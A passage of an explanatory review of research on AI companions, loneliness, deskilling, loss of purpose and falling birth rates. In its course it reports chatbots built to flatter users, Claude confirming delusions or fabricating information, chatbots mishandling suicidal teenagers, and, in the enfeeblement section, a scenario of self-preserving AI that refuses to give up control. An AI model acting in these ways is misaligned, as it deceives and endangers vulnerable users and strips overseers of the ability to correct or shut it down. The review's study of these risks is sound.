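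The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season might explain this. The trial included little heavy use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than they were assigned, and the heaviest user averaged 28, far less than someone who spends every evening with a companion.

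### Why lonely heavy users prove little

Chatbot use and loneliness could be linked because lonely people turn to chatbots. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to use it for companionship. Something else could also cause both, such as moving to a new city or falling ill, which can leave a person with fewer people to see and more free time.

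Adjusting for loneliness at the start of a study removes only part of the problem, because it can't account for what happens later. If a participant's marriage breaks down in the second week, for example, they will probably be lonelier by the fourth and may well chat more with the AI in the meantime.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (standardised coefficient −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But only the second survey measured time with others, so the researchers can't tell which came first. Intensive use at the start had no significant direct link to well-being a year later. It predicted lower well-being only through continued heavy use, and that indirect link was tiny (−0.03).

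About a quarter of the people who returned (108) had given up the chatbots altogether, so some people can quit companions. Nearly two-thirds of the original sample did not return, though, and they may have behaved differently.

Loneliness and chatbot use could also reinforce each other. According to PsyPost, a twelve-month study by the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn suggests that lonely people may turn to chatbots for companionship and that this may make them lonelier. If so, both effects contribute to the association between heavy use and loneliness, and researchers can't tell from a survey alone how much each contributes.

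### What happens when researchers choose the chatbot

Random assignment avoids these problems, at least for moderate use. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. People who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their dealings with family and friends, but the measure did not separate good impacts from bad ones. Four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. The trial was small and could easily have missed a modest effect.

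Kirk and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with the 2,028 British adults from their survey. They adjusted the internal workings of an AI model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The warmer versions made no detectable difference to social health, a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. The estimate was 0.04 standard deviations in their favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.10, so any harm from warmth over the month was probably small. But every group used AI, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been better off without any.

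The participants did become attached. On a 100-point scale, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet the warm versions left people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

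Ibrahim and colleagues have come closest to testing Galloway's claim about conflict. They compared a sycophantic chatbot, which they had designed to agree with users, with a neutral one that offered several perspectives. In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two. Those who got the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand them (a difference of 0.18 standard deviations).

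In a longer experiment, 1,364 people took part for three weeks, and those in the chatbot groups discussed personal matters with their chatbot every other day. People with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend less time with others.

This gives Galloway some support, because flattery seems to have made participants slightly less satisfied with real people. But the difference was a fifth of a point, and people can be less satisfied with their friends and still get along with them. The experiment didn't have participants settle an actual quarrel. A better test would observe couples or friends arguing before and after months of chatbot use.

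The market may not correct the problem. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood.

### Two weeks without AI

The best evidence of displacement comes from people who mostly weren't looking for company. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. A browser extension blocked the main services.

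Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that went without AI for two weeks than in the group that went without it for one day, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also had more in-person interactions, by 0.18 standard deviations. The average increase in time spent socialising could have been chance (0.13, p = 0.077), although the gap between the groups widened over time. Two weeks after the ban ended, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations.

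About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations. Giving it up could still make them less lonely, because asking for help is also a reason to talk to somebody. Some participants asked their family for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues when they could no longer ask ChatGPT. Only 7.7% of the written responses mentioned this kind of substitution, and 42% described little or no change in their social lives, so the average effect probably came from a minority of participants.

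One reason for caution is that the participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. Another is that about 14% of the two-week group dropped out, compared with 26% of the one-day group, which could distort the comparison if the people who left differed from those who stayed. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for the dropouts.

If the finding holds, everyday AI use displaces some human contact, but the effect seems reversible. People began seeing more of one another within two weeks. Loneliness also fell most among those who had used ChatGPT for longest, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that long use destroys the ability to connect. The study provides less evidence about people who are in love with a chatbot, since few of its participants used AI mainly for company.

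### Dependence, delusions and suicide

An average can hide serious harm to a few people. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of their participants as showing signs of dependence, meaning that over the month they grew sadder about parting from the chatbot while liking it less. This is far from a diagnosis, because it depends on the direction of two trends for each person, and ordinary ups and downs would put some people in the category by chance. The comparison between groups is more informative. For every 11 people who had emotional conversations with a warm chatbot instead of political ones with a cold chatbot, one more person showed the pattern. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, Fang and colleagues recorded a low average score for emotional dependence after a week, 1.45 on the five-point scale.

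Trials of a few thousand volunteers are too small to measure rare mental health crises. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated from ChatGPT conversations that in a given week about 0.15% of users showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For every 100 million weekly users, that would mean 150,000 people with signs of suicidal planning or intent and 70,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

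These rates measure distress among ChatGPT users, whatever its cause. Around one in twenty American adults has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are in crisis. To learn whether chatbots make such crises more common, researchers would need to compare similar people who do and don't use them.

Individual cases can still show that something went badly wrong. Galloway describes two American teenagers who died by suicide, Adam Raine at 16 and Sewell Setzer at 14. Raine had confided his suicidal thoughts and plans to ChatGPT for months, and Setzer had used Character.AI day and night. Their parents hold the companies responsible. Galloway also cites press reports of delusional conversations with chatbots that ended in institutionalisation, divorce or death. A chatbot that responds dangerously to a suicidal child needs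 fixing, however rare such cases are. But individual cases can't establish the overall effect of chatbots on suicide, partly because newspapers don't report on people who felt better after a conversation.

### Children and robots

Children have less experience of human relationships to fall back on, so anything that impaired their ability to form them might do lasting damage. *Can You Help Me?* (Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that children trusted a robot more when it asked them for help. They also felt closer to it when it asked for help with an emotion than when it only mentioned having one. A robot that seems to need something may therefore create a stronger bond than an undemanding one, and a company could build in neediness for that reason.

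Families can stay attached to a robot after it has served its original purpose. Scimex's *When retired robots become part of the family* describes families who kept Luka, a reading robot, on display in their homes. Some children made up bedtime stories for it or used it to soothe a younger sibling. In these cases the robot seems more like a favourite teddy bear than a rival to the parents, and the sibling presumably got more attention as a result. Nozawa and Kato (2025) suggest in *Effects of sensory reactivity and haptic interaction on children's anthropomorphism* that robots designed for touch could help children develop attachments and social skills, but caution that they won't suit every child.

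The Luka robot reads picture books, and a robot that could hold a real conversation might compete more seriously for a child's attention. To test this, researchers would have to measure children's ties to parents and friends as well as their fondness for the robot.

### What would show lasting displacement?

If AI companions are displacing human relationships across a population, the change should be visible in how people spend their time. To detect it, researchers would need something like several years of time diaries from a representative sample, and a way to separate the effect of AI from everything else that keeps people at home. Galloway himself says loneliness among young American adults has been rising since 1976, so a further rise would not by itself show that chatbots were responsible. Researchers can't randomly assign people to a decade of AI companionship, but if one country restricted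 companion apps and a similar neighbour didn't, they could compare what happened to friendships in each.

They would also have to study people other than the users. When someone starts spending their evenings with a chatbot, their friends lose company too, and Zhang and colleagues warn that such losses could weaken whole communities. A trial that follows only the users will miss this, but one that assigned whole schools or student residences to different rules on AI could detect it.

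To show that the damage lasts, researchers would then have to check whether people rebuild their friendships after they stop using AI. No study has done all of this, and none has shown lasting displacement across a population. The randomised trials described here lasted a month at most, and the year-long survey of Character.AI users can't establish cause. Zhao and colleagues did show that AI use can displace some human contact, but much of their evidence was that people's social lives improved after they stopped using AI.

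## Could reliance on AI wear away human skill, judgement and purpose?

Enfeeblement is the loss of human skill and self-reliance that comes from delegating tasks to machines. Some writers think it would make life worse, and others think it could leave humanity unable to run its own affairs. Lost skills may be slow to recover, because relearning them takes practice and often a skilled teacher.

### Two arguments about decline

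In an essay for The Conversation, Eisikovits expects AI to erode judgement, chance encounters and critical thinking. People learn to judge whom to hire or lend to by making those decisions, so they are likely to get worse at them as algorithms take over. Recommendation engines replace chance discoveries of places and hobbies with predictions. If ChatGPT ends writing assignments, universities lose one of their main ways of teaching students to think. Eisikovits writes that "the human species will survive such losses".

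Some of the three losses would be harder to repair than others. Someone who misses chance discoveries can ignore the recommendations and browse a bookshop tomorrow, but someone who has never had to assess a job applicant might need years to learn how. Eisikovits gives no measurements of any of these losses.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, takes the worry much further. In its account, competition pushes firms to automate, and business then moves too fast for people to keep up, which gives firms a reason to hand even more over to AI. People have little reason to spend years learning skills they will never need. Eventually nobody understands how the institutions work, so people could not run them even if they took back control. Stuart Russell compares humanity to "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines", as quoted in *Care, Human Enfeeblement,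 and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026).

Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will lose their leverage once nobody needs their work. The enfeeblement argument is that people could keep every legal power and still lack the competence to use it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that they may become unable to recognise bad advice from an AI system, and so might not realise that anything was wrong. Enfeeblement could also make other dangers worse. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that a population with impaired judgement would still inherit hazardous technologies from earlier generations, and might mismanage them.

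All of this assumes that people who delegate a task get worse at it, and that they stay worse.

### Doctors before and after AI

Colonoscopy is a good test of the first assumption because clinics record what their doctors find. The doctors, called endoscopists, search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to spot adenomas. The centres used the software on some days and not on others. The study compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

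Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 endoscopists who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the doctors began using AI software, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they began using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and paid less attention without it.

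The drop in detection may have other explanations. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so they may have been hurrying. Detection with the software on was 25.3%, also below the old unaided rate, though that difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload or a change in patients would explain this at least as well as a loss of skill.

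A Norwegian trial had a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of colonoscopies before they had AI and 39.5% with it. After the researchers took the software away, the rate was 36.3%, which was no different from the starting rate once they adjusted for the mix of patients. The rate for the six experienced doctors stayed between 27% and 28% throughout.

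Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may wear off. But the less experienced Norwegians had many months of extra practice by the final phase, which could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, so the evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse is thin.

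### Students who never learn the skill

Students who rely on AI may never acquire the skill. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. The trial took place in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version designed to protect learning, and some without AI.

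The ordinary chatbot raised grades on the practice problems by 48%, and the protective version raised them by 127%. When the pupils then worked without help, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The protective version largely avoided this harm. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils had used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch.

Even a few minutes of AI help can affect how people perform once it ends. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which adults solved fraction problems, some of them with an AI assistant that was later removed without warning. In the better controlled of the two fraction experiments, people who had lost the assistant solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for those who never had it. The drop was concentrated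 among the 61% who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers. Those who asked for hints did about as well as people who never had it. Participants lost no money by skipping a problem, so the lower scores may reflect annoyance at losing the assistant as much as reduced ability.

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) examined 30 months of records for 26,811 secondary-school pupils in one Chinese county. After six months with AI, pupils' homework scores were 18% higher and they finished each assignment in 45 minutes instead of 64, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Scores on the entrance exams for high school and university also fell, by 24% and 18%, but the full drop took about two years to appear, so short trials could miss much of the harm.

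The pupils chose when to start using AI. Strömberg and colleagues compared adopters with pupils who never adopted, which controls for fixed differences between the two groups but not for changes that began at the same time as the AI use, such as a loss of interest in school. Still, the results are consistent with pupils having AI do their homework. About 80% of the users finished their homework exceptionally fast and got high marks on it, and most of the loss was among them. Users who spent as long on homework as everyone else lost little.

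In response to this last finding, Blake Richards, a researcher at Google, said that AI users do as well as others or better after adjustment for study time. *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay, replies that this adjustment removes the main result, because AI is the reason they studied less. The essay is right about the size of the harm, but Richards's comparison helps explain its cause. If the cause is missed practice, schools can bring the practice back. They may already be doing so, since the loss after five months of AI use shrank from around 25% in early 2023 to around 16% by June 2025.

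### When AI improves learning

The largest randomised trial found that AI tools helped students learn. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) studied 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. They encouraged lecturers to design their own AI tools, and randomly chose which classes would get them immediately and which a term later. Many lecturers built tutors that asked questions or made students attempt a problem before showing the answer. On exams that banned AI, students with the tools scored 0.32 standard deviations higher, enough to move someone from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.06 to 0.59, and the trial can't show which designs worked.

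Students can benefit from an ordinary chatbot too. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, and let about half of them use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later the advantage was 3.9 points, which could be due to chance. Only 9% of those who used AI had it do the work for them, and their advantage in essay quality had vanished by the second week. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. *StudentBench* (2026) reports that students gained equally from AI and human tutors on questions from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study.

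Most of these results make sense if people learn only when they do the thinking themselves rather than leave it to the AI. The share who chose to think for themselves differed between groups, and so did their incentives. The American undergraduates knew that they would be tested within the hour and that their payment depended on the result. The Chinese teenagers had a marked assignment every weekend and an entrance exam that might be years away.

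Hendrycks and colleagues could fairly reply that the encouraging studies all end with an exam that students want to pass. Their argument concerns a world in which no employer cares about the result, and good tutoring software would do little for people with no reason to use it. But people learn many things without being paid, such as chess, even though computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s. It is unclear whether enough people would also learn necessary but less enjoyable skills, such as sewage treatment, without pay.

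### Letting a chatbot decide

Eisikovits worries most about judgement, which is harder to test than skill with fractions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to rate each of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025 for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. A user whose actions were at risk might ask for the exact words of every message to a romantic partner and how many hours to wait before sending it.

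Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. The researchers also looked for evidence of actual harm, such as a user who sent a message Claude had written and then regretted it because "it wasn't me". They found that users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret taking advice don't always come back to say so.

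About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for harm, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Users also rated the potentially harmful conversations more favourably than average. In feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, the share of such conversations seemed to grow, though Sharma and colleagues can't say whether Claude, its users or the kind of people who send feedback had changed.

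The study gives only limited support to Eisikovits. Sharma and colleagues looked at single conversations, so they didn't measure whether anyone's judgement got worse over time, and people have always turned to friends, priests and horoscopes for advice. They also point out that losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars can still go where they want using satellite navigation. By that standard, the skills to worry about are those people need to see their situation accurately and act on their own values.

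### Would people without work lose their purpose?

*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* argues that Russell's account of enfeeblement misses the greater danger, "a dilution of our meaningful engagement in the world and with each other". On this view, people find out what matters to them partly by being responsible for things, and they would have less to be responsible for in an automated world. The paper's argument is philosophical and presents no data, but there is plenty of research on people who have stopped working.

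The most discouraging evidence comes from research on unemployment. When the textile mill in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that people borrowed fewer library books, although they had far more time to read. Jahoda later argued that, besides pay, a job provides daily structure, contact with others, shared goals and status. The psychologists Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser pooled more than 300 studies in 2009 and found psychological problems in 34% of unemployed people, compared with 16% of those with jobs. Part of the gap exists because people in poor mental health are more likely to lose their jobs, but studies that follow people over time suggest that unemployment itself also harms mental health.

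Retirement seems much easier on people than unemployment. The most telling evidence is a 2014 study by the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, which found that unemployed people in Germany became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they retired. They still had no job, but nobody expected them to work any longer. Andrew Clark found in British data that unemployment hurts less where more people nearby are also unemployed. Much of the misery of unemployment therefore seems to come from falling short of what others expect, and that part might fade if hardly anyone had a job.

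Unearned income doesn't seem to make people miserable either. Large winners in Swedish lotteries were still more satisfied with their lives than comparable players more than a decade later. But most winners kept working and cut their hours only modestly. In an American trial that paid a thousand people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, recipients worked only about an hour less a week than the comparison group. These studies are therefore evidence about the effects of having more money, and provide very little evidence about the effects of having no work.

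None of these groups lives in a world where most work is automated. Unemployed people have lost work that their neighbours still have, so their unhappiness may overstate the problem. Retirees' experience probably understates it, because they have a career to look back on, mostly stopped work at a normal age and feel they earned their pensions. Lottery winners can go back to work if they get bored. Nobody has studied a generation that grew up expecting that no employer would ever need them. Such people would escape the shame of unemployment, but they would have no career to look back on, and schools would have to give children a different reason to study.

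People without paid work would probably still have children, friends and neighbours who needed them. Much of people's sense of purpose has always come from outside paid work, and a parent would still matter to a toddler even if a machine could change nappies. If AI also took over most of these unpaid roles, research on jobs would be no guide to the effect on people's sense of purpose.

### Which skills could people get back?

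Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, observes that societies have historically recovered from technological change by forming new skills. If AI weakened people's ability to do that, societies would find it harder to recover. Fan doesn't claim that this is happening across the population, and argues that current data can't show whether it is. AI companies' records show people using expertise they already have, while experiments measure learning only in narrow settings. The shortage of jobs for young people in occupations exposed to AI is a reason to find out, because many professions train future experts by giving beginners simple cases.

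People can relearn some skills largely from records. Mathematics, law and programming are well documented, so a determined student with textbooks, exercises and time can learn much of them alone. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars and brought it back in 2015, partly for fear of attacks on satellite navigation. Bringing it back was fairly easy because the tables and textbooks still existed.

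Other skills depend mostly on the people who practise them. In the 2000s the United States struggled for years to resume making a classified material for its nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, because it had kept few records of the process and most of the staff who knew it had left. Traditional Pacific navigation, which uses swells and birds as well as stars, had almost died out in Polynesia by the 1970s. Hawaiians revived it with the help of Mau Piailug, a master navigator from the Micronesian island of Satawal, who guided a canoe to Tahiti without instruments in 1976 and later taught others. Surgery, nursing and running a power station are probably closer to this kind of skill than to algebra.

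Such a loss would become permanent only if several things went wrong together. Every country would have to stop training people for decades, since a surgeon who qualifies at 30 can teach until at least 65. Armies, religious communities and hobbyists would all have to fail to preserve the skill. The records would have to disappear or become unintelligible, and people would have to be unable to learn from AI, which already teaches some subjects as well as human tutors do.

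The last condition is the hardest to meet as long as the AI works and cooperates. If it suddenly stopped working, people would need the skills immediately but would have lost the best means of learning them, and many might die before enough others had retrained. The survivors would still have a chance to rebuild. If the AI worked but would not give up control, its behaviour would be the main problem, and human incompetence would make that harder to fix. Hendrycks and colleagues' story ends this way, with self-preserving systems that nobody can switch off. Enfeeblement alone seems unlikely to be permanent, but it could leave people unable to correct a failure they might otherwise have fixed.

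That is a reason to keep some people in practice. Having everyone work without AI now and then may not be enough, since the Polish endoscopists still performed nearly half of their colonoscopies without it in the months when their detection rate fell. If that fall was a real loss of skill, a hospital would be safer with a few doctors who never use the software.

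## Could AI lower birth rates enough to threaten the species?

The most literal form of the claim that social decline threatens human survival is that people will have too few children. In this scenario, AI makes people less likely to form couples, or less confident that they can support a family, so they have fewer children. Births fall in every country and stay too low for centuries, and the population shrinks until nobody is left. If people instead forgot how to run their own affairs but kept having children, later generations might relearn those skills.

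Subhash Kak, a computer scientist at Oklahoma State University, expects machines to do nearly everything people now do for a living, and thinks people will hesitate to have children who would never find work. NDTV's *AI May Reduce World Population To 100 Million By 2300* quotes his warning that the world could have as few as 100 million people by 2300 or 2380. The sociologist Brad Wilcox and his co-author Grant Martsolf worry more narrowly about working-class men, because women are less likely to marry men without good jobs or to stay married to them. Mind Matters' *If AI Takes Too Many Jobs, Could the Birth Rate Plummet?* reports that they cite a Harvard study in which a couple's risk of divorce was 33% higher if the husband was unemployed, but no higher if the wife was.

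Other writers think technology will compete directly with human partners. The economics writer Noah Smith argues in Asia Times that phones and social media are already replacing family life, and that unless something reverses the fall in births, humanity will "shrink and dwindle as a species". He admits that the evidence is mostly correlational.

### Birth rates in 2026

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. Where child mortality is low, a rate of about 2.1, called replacement fertility, keeps a population constant without migration.

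The economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) write in *Terra Incognita* that global fertility has probably just fallen below the replacement rate for the first time. They put that rate at about 2.20 births per woman, higher than in rich countries because more children die young in poor ones. Many poor countries keep incomplete birth records, so nobody can be sure exactly which year fertility fell below replacement. Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy?* gives a fertility rate of about 2.25 for 2023, slightly above replacement. According to Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, the two economists expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, whereas the United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Recent counts seem to favour the lower forecast.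 In 37 countries, parents had about 1.65 million fewer babies than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%.

AI companions can't have started this decline. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick split fertility figures since 1950 for 236 countries and territories into a shared global component and a separate trend for each country. The shared component peaked in 1978. Of the separate trends, 219 are downward and none is levelling off. Goldin (2025) notes in *The Downside of Fertility* that American and European birth rates have been below replacement since the mid-1970s. The recent falls have been steepest in low- and middle-income countries, and among poorer and less educated women, who are unlikely to have been the heaviest users of chatbots. South Korea's rate fell to about 0.72 in 2023, the year after ChatGPT was released, and has since risen to around 0.8. The rise doesn't show that chatbots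 increase birth rates, but it counts against blaming them for the fall.

Economists disagree about what caused the fall in fertility. Goldin emphasises a mismatch between women, who gained independence, and men, who benefited more from traditional roles and gave them up slowly. Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, describe "shifting priorities", in which parenthood has become less central to adult life as people have gained other ways to spend their time and money. Fernández, Berniell and Onofri (2026), in *Falling Fertility*, studied the fall in the number of children people intend to have. The largest contributor was that fewer people believe men or women need children to lead a fulfilled life.

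Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that none of the usual explanations fits the whole pattern. They suspect the cause is modernity itself, which makes a third child expensive and remaining childless easier. They think smartphones have sped up the decline more than they have caused it. They also say AI could change the outlook, but they don't say in which direction. If AI does lower births, it will add to a decline that began half a century earlier for other reasons.

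### Robots, jobs and marriage

The nearest thing to a test of Kak's argument is research on industrial robots, which have been taking over factory work since the 1990s. *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility* (Anelli, Giuntella and Stella, 2024) compared American regions with more and less exposure to these robots. In the more exposed regions, men's income fell relative to women's, as did the share of men who were working or looking for work. Divorces rose by 9% and cohabitation by 10%, according to WIA Report's *New Study Examines Impact of Industrial Robots* (2021). Marriages fell by about 1%, which could be chance.

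Married couples in those regions had 12% fewer children, but births outside marriage rose by 15%, and overall fertility didn't change. The robots seem to have changed the kind of family American children grew up in. The divorces give some support to Wilcox and Martsolf, but Kak's argument depends on a fall in overall fertility.

Birth rates might fall elsewhere. In Japan, only 2.4% of births in 2020 were outside marriage, so a woman who doesn't marry usually has no children. If AI damaged men's prospects there as robots did in parts of America, births outside marriage would be much less likely to offset a fall in births within marriage.

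In Europe the effect seems to depend on the region. Matysiak, Bellani and Bogusz (2023), in *Industrial Robots and Regional Fertility in European Countries*, examined Czechia, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom. Robots tended to lower fertility in heavily industrial regions and in those with less educated populations, while better-educated and more prosperous regions may have had more births. Unemployment didn't rise along with robot use in any of the six countries. Matysiak and colleagues think automation can discourage parenthood even without raising unemployment, because people who have to retrain or accept insecure work may put off having children. They cite research on the United States, where births kept falling after the Great Recession even though unemployment had recovered. Low unemployment may therefore not be enough to protect the birth rate.

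Economic theory doesn't settle whether AI would raise or lower birth rates either. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Wabenga Yango, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which people divide their time between work and children, and firms invest in AI alongside ordinary machinery. AI makes workers more productive in this model, so wages rise and people can afford slightly more children. The effect reverses only if firms can substitute AI for workers far more easily than standard estimates suggest, which Wabenga Yango considers implausible.

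But those estimates come from earlier technologies. Kak assumes that AI will be able to do almost any job, a case the model leaves out. So the model and Kak's prediction are compatible. Births might rise a little while AI helps workers and fall once it replaces them. So far, employment figures show AI helping workers much more than replacing them.

Even mass unemployment might not reduce births if people still had money. *Fortunate Families?* (Cesarini et al., 2023) found that Swedish men who won large lottery prizes were more likely to marry and had more children afterwards, while winning made little difference to how many children women had. Most winners kept working, so this is only indirect evidence about a world without jobs, but it suggests that Kak should worry more about lost income than lost work.

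### Single life with better entertainment

An argument about AI companionship needs different evidence. *A Quantitative Model of Non-Marriage and Fertility* (Yanagimoto, 2026) examines whether video games, social media and other better leisure options have made single life in Japan more attractive than marriage. In a 2021 survey of single people aged 25 to 34, 22.4% of the men and 24.5% of the women said they were single partly because they enjoyed their hobbies. More mentioned the freedom of being single (26.6% of the men and 31% of the women).

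Single people in Japan, particularly women, have reason to expect marriage to reduce their free time. In the year after a first birth, Japanese mothers had 34 fewer hours of leisure a week than before, and fathers had 7 fewer. When both partners worked, the one with the higher wage tended to have more leisure.

Yanagimoto models these patterns as the result of people's decisions. In the model, single people meet at random and marry only if both expect to be better off. Couples then bargain over work, housework and leisure, and decide whether to have children. Yanagimoto fitted the model to Japanese data from 2019–2023, then used it to work out what had changed since 2005–2009. The model accounts for 21.1% of the decline in marriage and 73.1% of the decline in fertility between the two periods.

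Those figures combine the effects of three changes: better leisure technology, higher wages for women and a more equal division of housework. Leisure technology had the largest effect on fertility, but it accounts for only part of the 73.1%. Yanagimoto doesn't measure the quality of games or social media directly. The model represents better leisure technology as an increase in how much people value free time, so the results would look the same if people valued free time more for some other reason.

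These findings offer only an analogy for AI, not evidence about it, because the data mostly describe a country where hardly anyone had a chatbot to talk to. An AI companion that makes evenings alone more pleasant might have the same effect as a better video game, and it might also meet a need for affection that games don't. AI could also have the opposite effect. After a first child, the Japanese mothers did 59 more hours of housework and childcare a week. If AI and household robots took over even a quarter of that, parents would get back much of the leisure that Yanagimoto thinks they are reluctant to give up.

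No study appears to have measured the effect of AI on births directly. The month-long trials of AI companions measured people's social lives but not their plans for children. Most people who began using chatbots as teenagers in 2023 haven't reached the age at which their parents started families. Researchers could start by repeating the robot studies with AI, for example by checking whether young people in the occupations most exposed to it are marrying later or having fewer children than others of the same age and education.

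### The mice of Universe 25

People who think comfort itself ends reproduction often cite a mouse colony. In July 1968 the American animal behaviour researcher John B. Calhoun put four pairs of mice into a pen he called Universe 25. It had plenty of food and water, no predators, and nesting space for 3,840 animals. The population reached about 2,200 after a year and a half. By then many mothers were neglecting or attacking their young. Some males fought constantly, while others withdrew and did little except eat, sleep and groom themselves. Almost no pups survived after that, and the colony died out. Calhoun described the experiment in *Death Squared* (1973) and drew explicit parallels with human society.

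The parallels are weak. Young mice in the wild move away when they can't find a place in the group, but Calhoun's mice couldn't leave, and he thought this caused much of the damage. All the mice descended from the same eight founders, so inbreeding may also have harmed them. Calhoun had no similar pen with less food or more exits for comparison, so it is impossible to say whether abundance, crowding or something else was responsible.

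In the Universe 25 mouse experiment, pups were born and then died of neglect. In countries with very low fertility, people use contraception to have few children or none, and the children they do have are more likely to survive than at almost any time in history. Crowding is also a poor explanation for low human fertility, since Finland has about 18 people per square kilometre and a fertility rate below 1.3. In the 1970s people mostly read the experiment as a warning about overpopulation, and some now read it as a warning about population decline, but a single pen of mice is weak evidence for either.

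### China's rules on human-like AI

China has already restricted AI companions nationwide. On April 10, 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued rules, effective July 15, on AI services that imitate a person's character and way of talking in order to provide continuing emotional interaction. The rules don't cover customer service, work, teaching or research tools that lack this kind of interaction.

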